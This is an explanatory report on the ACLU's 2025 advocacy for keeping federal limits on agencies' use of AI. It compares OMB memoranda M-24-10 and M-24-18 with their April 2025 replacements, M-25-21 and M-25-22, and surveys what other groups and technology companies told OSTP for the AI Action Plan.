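# The ACLU's 2025 comments on the federal AI Action Plan

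## Federal rules on government AI before the 2025 request for comments

In the spring of 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies over constitutional rights, urged the federal government to keep the limits it had placed on its own use of artificial intelligence. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the spending and management of federal agencies, was rewriting those limits at the time. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, was preparing an AI Action Plan and had asked the public what to include.

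The federal limits on agencies' use of AI were about a year old when the request for comments was issued. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, told agencies to test and monitor any AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that did not comply. The memorandum, usually called M-24-10, drew its authority from President Biden's October 2023 executive order and from two acts of Congress, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. The statutes matter for what came later because a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order but not a statute.

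### How M-24-10 worked

Agencies first had to review every current or planned use of AI and decide whether it was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". AI counted as rights-impacting when its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity, and the decision had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights and privacy, on equal opportunity in areas such as housing and jobs, or on access to critical government services. The definition of safety-impacting AI was similar but covered threats to life, the environment, infrastructure and strategic assets.

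An appendix listed fourteen groups of uses that OMB presumed to be rights-impacting, so officials did not have to reason from the definition every time. The policing entry included facial recognition, license plate tracking, crime forecasting, and risk scores for bail or parole. Other entries covered immigration risk assessments, emotion detection, tenant screening, hiring and firing, benefits fraud, the choice of whom to audit, and child custody recommendations. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could rebut the presumption for a particular system after a documented risk assessment. The officer then had 30 days to report the decision to OMB. The appendix covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but the definition required the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision, so an officer might conclude that a score a caseworker merely consults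 does not qualify.

Before using a rights-impacting system, an agency had to follow what OMB called minimum practices. It first had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit (with metrics where possible), its risks and the people most exposed to them, and the origin and quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not to use the system. The agency then had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to real deployment. If it lacked access to a vendor's code or data, it had to find another way to test, for instance by querying the system and studying its answers. Someone who had not been directly involved in developing the system then had to review the assessment and the test results. OMB called this review independent, though the agency's own chief AI officer or oversight board could conduct it.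 For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to check whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups or used other data as a stand-in for race or age, and it had to consult the communities affected.

Once the system was running, the agency had to watch for declining performance and new risks, repeat the real-world tests at least once a year, and train operators to resist automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's suggestion. The agency also had to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and give them a way to ask a human to reconsider it. People could also opt out of the AI in favor of a human. Most of these duties had qualifiers. Human review and the opt-out applied "where practicable", and agencies did not have to offer an opt-out when they used the AI solely to detect fraud or conduct a criminal investigation.

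Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. After that, an agency had to stop using any noncompliant rights-impacting or safety-impacting system unless it had a waiver or OMB had granted it a one-time extension of up to a year. Even after complying, an agency had to shut a system down if monitoring revealed unacceptable risks that it could not reduce, and stop using it for decisions if it could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination.

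M-24-10's enforcement was weak compared with the duties it imposed. It created no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a noncompliant system had no claim under it. Some commenters on the draft had wanted OMB to tie agency budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to the 208 submissions it received. Outsiders had to rely mostly on what agencies published. Each year an agency had to post an inventory of its AI use cases and a summary of every waiver with its justification.

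### The exceptions and the ACLU's objections

A chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer had to determine in writing, after a risk assessment, that complying would increase the overall risk to people's rights or safety, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. OMB did not define either of these grounds.

M-24-10 also excluded all AI used as part of a national security system, as defined by federal law. Intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices and the inventory even for their other AI, and the Defense Department did not have to list its uses individually. In October 2024, the White House issued a separate policy for national security systems, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National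 Security*, an accompanying framework prohibited some uses and set minimum practices for others, with annual waivers available on grounds much like those in M-24-10.

The ACLU (2023) had objected to most of this at the draft stage, in 26 pages of comments dated 5 December 2023. It supported the draft's core, especially the list of presumed uses and the duty to drop harmful systems, and urged OMB not to narrow either. It pointed out that Biden's order exempted national security *systems*, not entire intelligence and defense agencies. It also read the Advancing American AI Act as not expressly exempting intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. The ACLU therefore argued that OMB could apply those practices to the agencies' other AI. It said OMB should at least make every agency identify the systems it labels "national security" and explain why, since the label could shield ordinary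 policing and immigration work.

OMB answered that Biden's order required it to exclude national security systems, which is hard to dispute. Its answer on intelligence agencies was weaker. It said the Advancing American AI Act does not cover them, but it had also based M-24-10 on the AI in Government Act and OMB's older powers over federal information technology, and it did not explain why those did not cover intelligence agencies either.

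The ACLU cited an Idaho state agency that used an algorithm to set Medicaid benefits. The system cut some people's benefits by more than 30 percent without explanation, and the state and its vendor called its workings a trade secret. After the ACLU of Idaho won in court, the algorithm turned out to be a set of formulas in a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet. Few people would call that artificial intelligence, so the ACLU wanted OMB to make clear that simple systems counted. Under the final definition, no system was "too simple" to qualify, but systems that follow only human-defined rules were still excluded. The ACLU had asked OMB to delete that exclusion if it would exempt tools like Idaho's. Because the exclusion remained, a federal agency with a similar spreadsheet could still have argued that M-24-10 did not apply.

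The federal rules would not have covered Idaho's program anyway, because a state ran it. The ACLU asked OMB to cover state and local programs that receive federal money, and cited public housing in Scott County, Virginia, where cameras with facial recognition scanned passersby for people barred from the property. OMB only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when they set criteria for grants. For waivers, the ACLU asked for definitions, examples and annual public summaries, and suggested time limits. OMB adopted the summaries. The ACLU also wanted agencies to have to explain every adverse decision, and asked OMB to consider requiring notice before an agency used AI on someone. OMB required explanations only where other law already did, and recommended advance notice wherever feasible.

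When OMB released the final text on 28 March 2024, Cody Venzke, senior policy counsel at the ACLU, called it "an important step, but only a step". The organization welcomed the broad list of presumed uses and the new openness about waivers, but said that exceptions for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut the protections. The text supports the criticism of the national security exceptions, but the criticism of the law enforcement exceptions seems a little harsh. Police uses took up one of the longest entries on the presumed list, and police agencies still had to test their AI. The special allowances for police uses mostly concerned what an agency had to disclose, whom it had to consult and who could opt out.

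### M-24-18 and the companies that sell AI

An agency that buys an AI system can examine it only as far as the contract and the vendor allow. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) addressed that problem. This second memorandum, M-24-18, is dated 24 September 2024, and OMB released it on 3 October (White House, *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government*, 2024). Agencies had until 1 November to identify the contracts behind their rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and until 1 December to bring those contracts into compliance.

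Those contracts had to give the agency enough access and time to test the system in real conditions, or require the vendor to supply regular test results. They could not stop the agency from disclosing how it tested or what it found. Where practicable, vendors had to report serious malfunctions within 72 hours or on a timetable suited to the severity. If an agency needed information from the vendor to notify people of a decision or to hear their appeals, the contract had to require the vendor to provide it. That requirement addresses the trade-secret problem in Idaho. For facial recognition and other biometric systems, Young advised agencies to avoid products that rely on unlawfully collected data. She also recommended contract terms that permanently bar vendors from using agency data to train commercial AI without consent.

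M-24-18 had the same exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems, and it also exempted common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors. For AI contracts that affected neither rights nor safety, its rules were to apply to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum.

### The new administration and the request for information

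President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit a policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". The deadline was 24 March, one day after M-24-18's general contract rules were due to begin.

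The order called for revising the two memoranda and did not mention repealing them, so it was unclear how much of them would survive. The ACLU and twelve other groups wrote to OMB on 6 March arguing for keeping the protections, and in April the White House (2025) announced the replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22. Section 5 of the order also required officials to review everything done under Biden's order. If they could not undo an obstructive policy at once, they had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The waivers in M-24-10 arguably counted as such exemptions.

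The same order set a 180-day deadline, 22 July, for an AI action plan. On 6 February, on OSTP's behalf, the National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) in the Federal Register. This request for information (RFI), a government call for public views, sought "priority actions" for a plan meant to secure American dominance in AI and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". It blamed Biden's order for restricting private developers. That criticism applies poorly to M-24-10, which governed agencies' own use of AI, but better to M-24-18, which placed demands on companies through their contracts.

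The suggested topics included chips, data centers, energy, open-source development, cybersecurity, data privacy, regulation, procurement, export controls, and the use of AI "either in the private sector or by government". Civil rights and civil liberties were not on the list, but respondents could raise any AI policy topic. Each could file one response by 15 March. The limit was 15 pages, 11 pages fewer than the ACLU's 2023 comments.

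On 21 March, before the government had published any responses, the law firm Mintz (2025) put their number at 8,755. The higher figure now in general use, 10,068, comes from NITRD, the federal coordinating office for computing research that ran the exercise. It is the number of responses NITRD posted online after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. NITRD (2025) dates the published collection 24 April, so the public's advice on the action plan came out in the same month as OMB's replacement memoranda.

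A request for information (RFI) places few legal obligations on the government. When an agency proposes a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish the proposal or describe its substance, take comments, consider them and explain the final rule. Courts also expect the agency to answer significant objections, and they can strike down a rule if it does not. An RFI comes with no draft to criticize or final rule to challenge. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told prospective commenters in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that they were entitled to a "reasoned response", but the notice stated only that comments would be "taken into consideration".

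OMB had gone further in 2023 and 2024, although M-24-10 was a directive to agencies and not a regulation. OMB published a draft, asked eight questions about it, and then explained which suggestions it had accepted and which it had rejected. The 2025 notice included no commitment to explain such choices. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their submissions "without attribution", which makes it hard to trace any line of the eventual plan to a particular comment.

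## What the ACLU asked for in March 2025

Searches found no text of an ACLU response to OSTP's request for comments, so the best evidence of what the organization wanted that spring is a letter to OMB. The ACLU (2025) and twelve other groups sent this letter (the March letter) to OMB's director, Russell Vought, on 6 March, nine days before OSTP's deadline. The groups wrote about OMB's rewrite of M-24-10 and asked in a footnote that OMB also preserve the similar practices in M-24-18. They did not discuss chips, energy, state AI laws or most of the other topics on OSTP's list. The signatories included digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, civil rights groups such as the National Urban League, and two religious organizations.

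### The two requests

The groups asked OMB to keep M-24-10's transparency rules, including the AI use case inventories, and its minimum practices for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI.

The ACLU wanted inventory entries to stay in plain language and give enough detail for watchdogs, researchers and journalists to learn how agencies use AI in decisions about people. It also suggested that OMB consider making the inventories machine-readable. Agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, about three times as many as the year before, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology. Machine-readable inventories could have helped M-24-10's defenders, because comparing so many entries by hand is slow.

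The transparency request also covered the duty to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, since they can hardly point out an algorithm's mistakes if they don't know it was involved. The groups tied this duty to due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people notice and a chance to object before it takes away their liberty or property.

Of the minimum practices, the groups most emphasized those that could keep a bad system out of use or shut it down, such as real-world testing and independent review. They argued that realistic tests catch problems that examining the software alone would miss, because harm can also come from operators misreading the output or from using a model in a setting its designers never expected. They covered opt-outs, public consultation and human review in a single bullet point, as measures that "can provide additional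 safeguards".

The letter also lists uses of AI that the minimum practices should continue to cover. These include blocking, removing, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech; facial recognition and risk assessments in law enforcement; monitoring children in school; and trying to detect emotions, thoughts, impairment or deception. The list also includes copying someone's voice or likeness without consent, screening applicants for mortgages or apartments, setting terms of employment, and use in child welfare and custody decisions. All of these come from M-24-10's list of presumed uses. The groups left out some of its entries, including immigration risk assessments and license plate tracking, probably for brevity, since they asked OMB to keep the minimum practices as a whole.

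### How strong the arguments were

The groups gave three reasons for keeping these rules: AI already affects people's lives, federal law requires the protections, and President Trump's first administration started them.

The groups offered surprisingly little evidence that AI already affects people's lives, though few people would dispute it. In earlier comments, the ACLU (2023) described an Idaho formula that cut disabled people's benefits, but the March letter contains no comparable case. Its longest list of federal AI uses is quoted from a 2020 Trump order, and many of the items, such as weather modeling and predictive maintenance, are fairly harmless. The groups relied more on an argument about money. They wrote that AI "is not effective AI" if it harms rights and safety, and that the minimum practices save agencies from wasting funds and from "needless litigation".

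The legal argument mattered more, because OMB cannot rewrite a statute. The groups told Vought that the provisions they wanted to keep "are mandated by federal law". For the inventories, this is largely right. The Advancing American AI Act, in the passage they quoted, has each agency "prepare and maintain an inventory" of its AI use cases, so OMB could not simply abolish the inventories by memorandum. That passage does not say how detailed an entry must be, however, or whether the public must be able to understand it. OMB arguably had room to make the inventories much less useful. (Anyone looking up the act should note that the letter gives its public law number as 117-347. The correct number, 117-263, is in the Center for Democracy & Technology's response to OSTP.)

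The legal case for the minimum practices is much weaker. The groups cited the AI in Government Act, under which OMB must "identify best practices" for finding and reducing discriminatory impact, bias and unintended consequences. This requires OMB to write guidance, which can consist of recommendations. M-24-10 went much further by setting a compliance deadline, requiring annual tests and making agencies drop systems that failed. The quoted passage requires none of that, and it does not mention notifying people of adverse decisions, giving them a human to appeal to or letting them opt out. A replacement memorandum that only recommended a few ways to test for bias could plausibly have satisfied it.

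Due process fills part of the gap, since the Constitution can require notice and a hearing regardless of what OMB's memoranda contain. But the groups claimed only that the transparency rules "comport with" due process, not that the Constitution requires the particular notices in M-24-10. The two statutes probably prevented OMB from repealing M-24-10 without replacing it, but they did not prevent it from making most of the duties optional.

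The appeal to Trump's first term was the most tactful argument, and it was partly correct. Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, created the first framework for AI inventories, and Congress later wrote the inventory requirement into law. The order also told agencies to look for uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". M-24-10 set a similar test, whether the benefits "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology counted nine principles in the 2020 order, among them civil rights, transparency, performance monitoring and corrective measures. These can fairly be called precursors of M-24-10's rules, though the passages quoted in the March letter are general and contain no deadlines or detailed procedures.

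M-21-06, an OMB memorandum from November 2020, gave the groups weaker support. They quoted it repeatedly, including a line telling agencies to consider "in a transparent manner" how AI applications might affect discrimination, and presented it as part of the history of rules for the government's own AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology describes M-21-06 as guidance on how agencies should approach AI in the private sector. The quotations show that the first Trump administration took discrimination and public trust seriously when considering how to regulate companies, but not that it had set the same conditions for agencies, a difference OMB's staff were well placed to notice.

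### From "only a step" to an "effective compromise"

In March 2024 the ACLU complained that exceptions and waivers "significantly undercut" M-24-10. A year later it and its allies called the same memorandum "a functional, effective compromise". They did not mention waivers or the exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems, or ask OMB to strengthen any of the minimum practices. Trump's name appears 14 times in the seven pages and Biden's not at all.

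The ACLU was critical of the new administration. In an article about Trump's first weeks in office, Akselrod and Venzke, both ACLU lawyers, wrote that the president was undoing AI protections "at a breathtaking pace" and that the rollback showed the power of big technology companies. But they also described Biden's rules as "modest measures" and many of them as "basic, common sense steps". Venzke was also the contact person for the March letter.

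The ACLU probably changed its approach because its options had changed. In 2023 it was asking a fairly sympathetic administration to improve a draft, and criticizing the exceptions might have narrowed them. By March 2025 Trump had ordered OMB to rewrite the memorandum, and the realistic alternative to the existing text was a weaker one. Thirteen organizations also had to agree on the wording, which tends to make defending an existing text easier than proposing a new one. Calling the memorandum a compromise also didn't require the ACLU to withdraw its earlier criticisms. When OMB issued its replacement in April, the ACLU again connected American leadership in AI to public trust, so the framing seems to have been deliberate.

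Because the groups did not object to the waivers or the national security exemptions, OMB could keep both and still claim to have done what they asked.

### What other groups told OSTP about government AI

Other organizations praised Trump's first-term policies and still asked for more. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had not signed the March letter, based its response of 14 March on the same 2019 and 2020 documents. It recommended risk assessment, testing before and after deployment, central oversight by chief AI officers, privacy protection, public consultation and disclosure, most of which resembles M-24-10. It went further on criminal justice, asking that defendants be told when AI had produced evidence or leads against them, and that the Justice Department treat this notice as part of due process.

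The center also addressed the national security exemptions, which the March letter did not discuss. It accepted that some uses must stay secret but argued that secrecy can hide abuse. It therefore wanted the government to review AI inventories, impact assessments and key legal memoranda for possible declassification, and to report regularly to Congress. It supported an independent oversight body within the executive branch, with access to classified information.

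The center noted "with deep alarm" reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation associated with Elon Musk, was using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts. It asked the administration to disclose how DOGE was doing this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) raised the same concern and warned that the results were likely to be "irrational and discriminatory". The March letter does not mention DOGE. Its closest reference is a remark that transparency helps ensure responsible spending, which the groups called a top priority of Trump's.

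The Electronic Frontier Foundation had signed the March letter, but it made a more ambitious proposal in its own response. It argued that an agency should have to invite public comment before adopting an AI tool that informs decisions about who qualifies for a benefit, just as it would before changing the rules for those decisions. Unlike M-24-10, this would have given outsiders a basis for challenging such tools in court. It would also have been slow, and an agency that updates its software every few months might reasonably ask which updates count as a new tool.

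The foundation was more cautious about regulating private AI. It warned that aggressive regulation of general-purpose tools would favor large companies that can afford lawyers, and wanted regulators to focus on harmful uses. So at least one of the ACLU's allies partly agreed with the industry.

Another signatory, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), responded to OSTP with the Japanese American Citizens League and the National Consumer Law Center. They wanted at least yearly impact assessments, independent audits, and government purchasing that protects civil rights and privacy. They also urged developers and users of AI to search for "less discriminatory algorithms", meaning models that are equally accurate but have less unequal effects. They welcomed some government uses of AI, and suggested that housing and justice officials use it to find violations of fair housing law. Later that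 year, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) and other groups wrote that "numerous organizations from the civil rights movement" had filed comments on the plan.

### What the companies wanted

Technology companies instead mostly asked OSTP for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. OpenAI (2025) opened its response by quoting Trump's policy of American "global dominance" in AI. According to TechTarget, it argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". Google asked the government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, the most advanced models.

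In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued on behalf of startups, which the paper calls "Little Tech". *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, gives more of the firm's reasoning. The firm argued that the federal government should take the lead in regulating the market for AI models because that market is national. It also wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI rather than impose rules on developers because of speculative harms. The firm pointed out that small companies have to pay to comply with such rules, even though fraudsters are liable without them.

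None of this directly contradicts the March letter, since a startup's burden under a state law has little to do with whether a federal agency should test its own benefits software. But the two agendas overlap on procurement. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, the responses contained 476 recommendations on how the government buys AI. Common proposals included faster security approvals and standard commercial contract terms. Standard terms could easily omit the testing rights and disclosures that M-24-18 required and the ACLU wanted to preserve.

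Companies also disagreed among themselves. Carvão and colleagues report that True Ventures, another venture capital firm, called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". But IBM supported voluntary assessments for risky systems. Microsoft argued that people must trust AI before they will adopt it widely, which is close to what the ACLU and its allies told OMB. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for models that might threaten national security. The industry said almost nothing about discrimination. IFP found that developers of frontier models tended to avoid civil rights, ethics and evidence of risks, while advocacy organizations concentrated on civil rights, ethics, data and intellectual property.

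### What the totals can show

Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort all 10,068 responses. They counted 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Civil society thus accounts for about 97 percent of the responses they kept. But the category covers nearly everyone except technology companies and their investors, including private individuals, governments, trade associations and large companies in other sectors, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The totals therefore don't show that the public overwhelmingly sided with groups like the ACLU.

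IFP attributed 9,313 responses to individuals and found that around 95 percent of those concerned AI and copyright, often its effects on artists, rather than government AI. It judged more than 90 percent of the individual responses to be extremely short and without substance, a much harsher standard than the Harvard team's. Only 721 responses came from organizations. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, also found that individuals worried about AI's impact on life, while other respondents were more concerned with its development.

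The Harvard team also gave each response up to two labels for its general outlook on AI. It told the language model to favor the label "Public Interest AI" for responses about rights, consent or creative access. An illustrator angry that a company had trained a model on her drawings would probably get that label, and so would a group worried about facial recognition. Carvão and colleagues also place the Electronic Frontier Foundation in this camp, but the illustrator would presumably disagree with what it told OSTP, which was that training a model on copyrighted work probably does not infringe copyright and that compulsory licensing would mostly help large companies.

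Carvão and colleagues base their account of what civil society wanted from government AI mainly on a close reading of 45 responses, 11 of which came from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. The ACLU was not among them. They write that the Electronic Frontier Foundation called for civil rights audits, but the page they cite doesn't include that request. The recommendations there are public comment before an agency adopts a tool and a preference for technology developed in the open.

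## How OMB replaced the safeguards in April 2025

M-24-10 lasted just over a year. On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Trump's order, Russell Vought signed one memorandum to replace it and another to replace M-24-18. OSTP had stopped taking comments less than three weeks earlier. The AI Action Plan came out in July, months after OMB had decided what would happen to the safeguards that the ACLU wanted to keep.

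OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. In it, Vought urged agencies to adopt AI faster and to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed agencies' slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes. Yet OMB kept most of the minimum practices. The title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* fairly describes the rules on testing and monitoring. But OMB weakened or removed most of the rules that gave information and choices to the people affected, so the title fits those rules less well.

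The new memorandum makes two points similar to arguments in the March letter. OMB wrote in a footnote that the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum", so it agreed that the law called for some guidance. It also cited Executive Order 13960, the 2020 Trump order that the groups had praised, as a standard for trustworthy AI. OMB had its own reasons to cite the act and the order, so the letter may not have influenced either point.

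### Which systems the new rules cover

M-25-21 replaces the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories with a single category, high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to services, health, public safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. This definition roughly combines the two old ones, but OMB left out harm to the climate and the environment.

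OMB also merged the two lists of presumed uses into one. The full list, reproduced as *Memo 25-21* (2025) in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, still has a long entry for law enforcement, including facial recognition, crime forecasting and social media monitoring. But OMB removed emotion detection, the copying of people's voices, student monitoring and child custody recommendations. It also cut tenant screening and mortgage underwriting, leaving only public housing and federal loans, and limited the employment entry to federal jobs. The March letter had asked OMB to keep covering all of these uses.

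The immigration entry is also narrower. M-24-10's version covered tracking people's location for immigration purposes, using biometrics or social media to decide who may cross the border, and forecasting migration. The new entry covers risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the country. The law enforcement entry would cover much of the rest only if immigration enforcement counts as law enforcement.

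A use that is no longer on the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition. But OMB also weakened the presumption. M-24-10's presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the new one applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Whether AI serves as that basis is the question the presumption used to settle. OMB noted that AI can play a part in a listed activity without being high-impact. It also wrote that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human sign-off alone does not exempt a system from the rules.

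Rebutting the presumption is also easier. Before, only the chief AI officer could do it, and the officer had to report each case to OMB. Now another official can put the reasons in writing and notify the chief AI officer, who sends them to OMB only on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

### What OMB kept, changed and dropped

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
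|---|---|---|---|
| AI use case inventory | Annual and public, with plain-language entries | Annual and public, with no plain-language rule | Kept, but looser |
| Presumed uses | 14 groups for rights and 14 for safety | One list of 15, only where AI is a principal basis | Narrowed |
| Impact assessment | Benefits had to meaningfully outweigh risks | No such test, but an official must sign to accept the risk | Changed |
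| Real-world testing | In conditions as close as possible to deployment | Before deployment, reflecting expected real-world outcomes | Kept, but looser |
| Independent review | By someone not directly involved in development | By someone in the agency not involved in development | Kept |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with new real-world tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with testing and periodic review where feasible | Kept, but looser |
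| Duty to stop | For noncompliance or risks the agency could not reduce | Much the same, but limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices | Kept, with a new exception |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate | Kept |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
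| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, and stop if the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Describe data on protected classes and planned mitigation, and watch for violations of civil rights law | Weakened |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer, on two grounds, with a public summary | The same | Kept |
| National security | National security systems excluded; intelligence agencies exempt from the minimum practices | The same | Kept |

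The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal, because someone who loses a benefit can still ask for human review but may never learn that AI was involved.

The change on discrimination could matter just as much. Suppose a fraud detection model wrongly flags Black applicants twice as often as white applicants. M-24-10 required the agency to look for that gap. Under M-25-21, the agency could test the model on all applicants together, find an acceptable average and miss the gap. Civil rights laws still apply, and the agency must still watch for violations, but these are hard to spot without comparing groups. OMB also replaced the duty to consult affected communities with an option for users and the public to submit feedback.

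The signature on the impact assessment is arguably an improvement, because it makes one official answerable for the decision to use a system. The reviewer's comments must also go to that official, who can still sign despite any objections.

The exemption for pilots is a bigger gap. An agency can skip the minimum practices if a pilot is "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. M-24-10 had encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing but had not exempted them in this way.

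OMB also gave agencies another year to document the minimum practices, although M-24-10's deadline had already passed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) later wrote that M-25-21 had elements similar to the Biden guidance but used a more flexible, agency-driven model.

### Purchasing under M-25-22

The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), follows a similar pattern. Contracts must still let the agency comply with the minimum practices and test the system, either itself or by getting detailed results from the vendor. They must also address the use of government data, and agencies' contracting processes should ensure that vendors cannot train commercial AI on nonpublic agency data without explicit consent. OMB added a policy of buying American-made AI where the law allows. A July 2025 order added conditions about ideological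 bias.

OMB left several of M-24-18's protections out of M-25-22. Agencies no longer have to seek contract terms that make vendors report serious malfunctions promptly, supply the results of bias tests or help with notices to the public. Under M-24-18, contracts also could not stop agencies from disclosing how they tested a system or what they found. M-25-22 protects only their right to disclose the vendor's testing methods and the results "internally". A vendor could apparently insist that unflattering results stay inside the government, a problem similar to the trade-secret dispute the ACLU had described in Idaho.

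The new purchasing rules apply to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025 and to contract renewals after that date. An older contract for a risky system can keep its terms until renewal, which M-24-18 did not allow, even though the agency's use of the system must comply with M-25-21.

### Facial recognition under both sets of rules

Under the 2024 rules, a federal law enforcement agency that wanted its agents to photograph people and search for their faces in a database would have started by presuming that the system was rights-impacting.

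M-24-18, archived as AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), contained detailed advice on buying a facial recognition system. The agency was to avoid unlawfully collected data and check that the system was accurate enough across different groups in real operations. Where practicable, the vendor was to submit the system to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that tests such software. The system was to reject poor photos, keep detailed logs and, where possible, return a list of candidates with similarity scores.

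The agency then had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, check for differences in accuracy between groups and get an independent review. Consulting suspects was impractical, but Young suggested that consulting a representative group might be appropriate. If a match led to an arrest, the agency had to tell the person that AI was involved, though it could delay this during an active investigation, for example until some point before the trial. It did not have to let suspects opt out.

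Under the 2025 rules, facial recognition remains on the list. A careful agency would still test the system, write the assessment, get the review, train its agents and monitor the results. But it would not have to compare error rates between groups or tell the arrested person about the match. It could also begin with a pilot. For biometric systems, OMB promised "playbooks" in place of M-24-18's detailed contract terms.

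Or the agency could argue that a match is only a lead that an agent must confirm, so the software is not a principal basis for the arrest. M-24-10's definition allowed the same argument, but the agency's chief AI officer had to make it and send the evidence to OMB. The argument is plausible if agents check fingerprints or documents before they detain anyone, but much weaker if they detain people mainly because a phone shows a match.

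### The ACLU's reaction and the first doubts

The ACLU responded quite favorably in a press release the day OMB issued the guidance. It welcomed OMB's decision to keep testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight, appeals and the duty to discontinue unsafe or unfair systems. It objected that OMB had removed some protections for transparency and civil rights enforcement, but the only one it named was notice of adverse actions. It did not mention opt-outs, the comparisons between demographic groups or the shorter list of presumed uses. A press release written that quickly was not a full legal analysis, and the ACLU had good reason to fear weaker guidance.

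Within two weeks, civil rights advocates were arguing in Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025) that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was not living up to the new text. DHS had made a deal to get tax data from the Internal Revenue Service on people suspected of being in the country illegally, and it planned to screen social media with automated tools. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said OMB's protections for immigration uses were "largely missing" from the tax agreement. The ACLU's Cody Venzke told Axios that AI would probably help match names to tax records, and that he had not seen any testing or reporting on the technologies DHS was deploying. A Treasury spokesperson replied that the agreement set up a secure process and had a legal basis.

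The critics had little evidence at that point. Venzke was guessing about the role of AI in the tax deal, and agencies had almost a year left to document the minimum practices. Events after the deadline give the critics more support.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) treated it as the administration's current AI policy in September 2026, and there is no sign that OMB has replaced it since.

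Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, then contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reported mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, such as software that helps review colonoscopies, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

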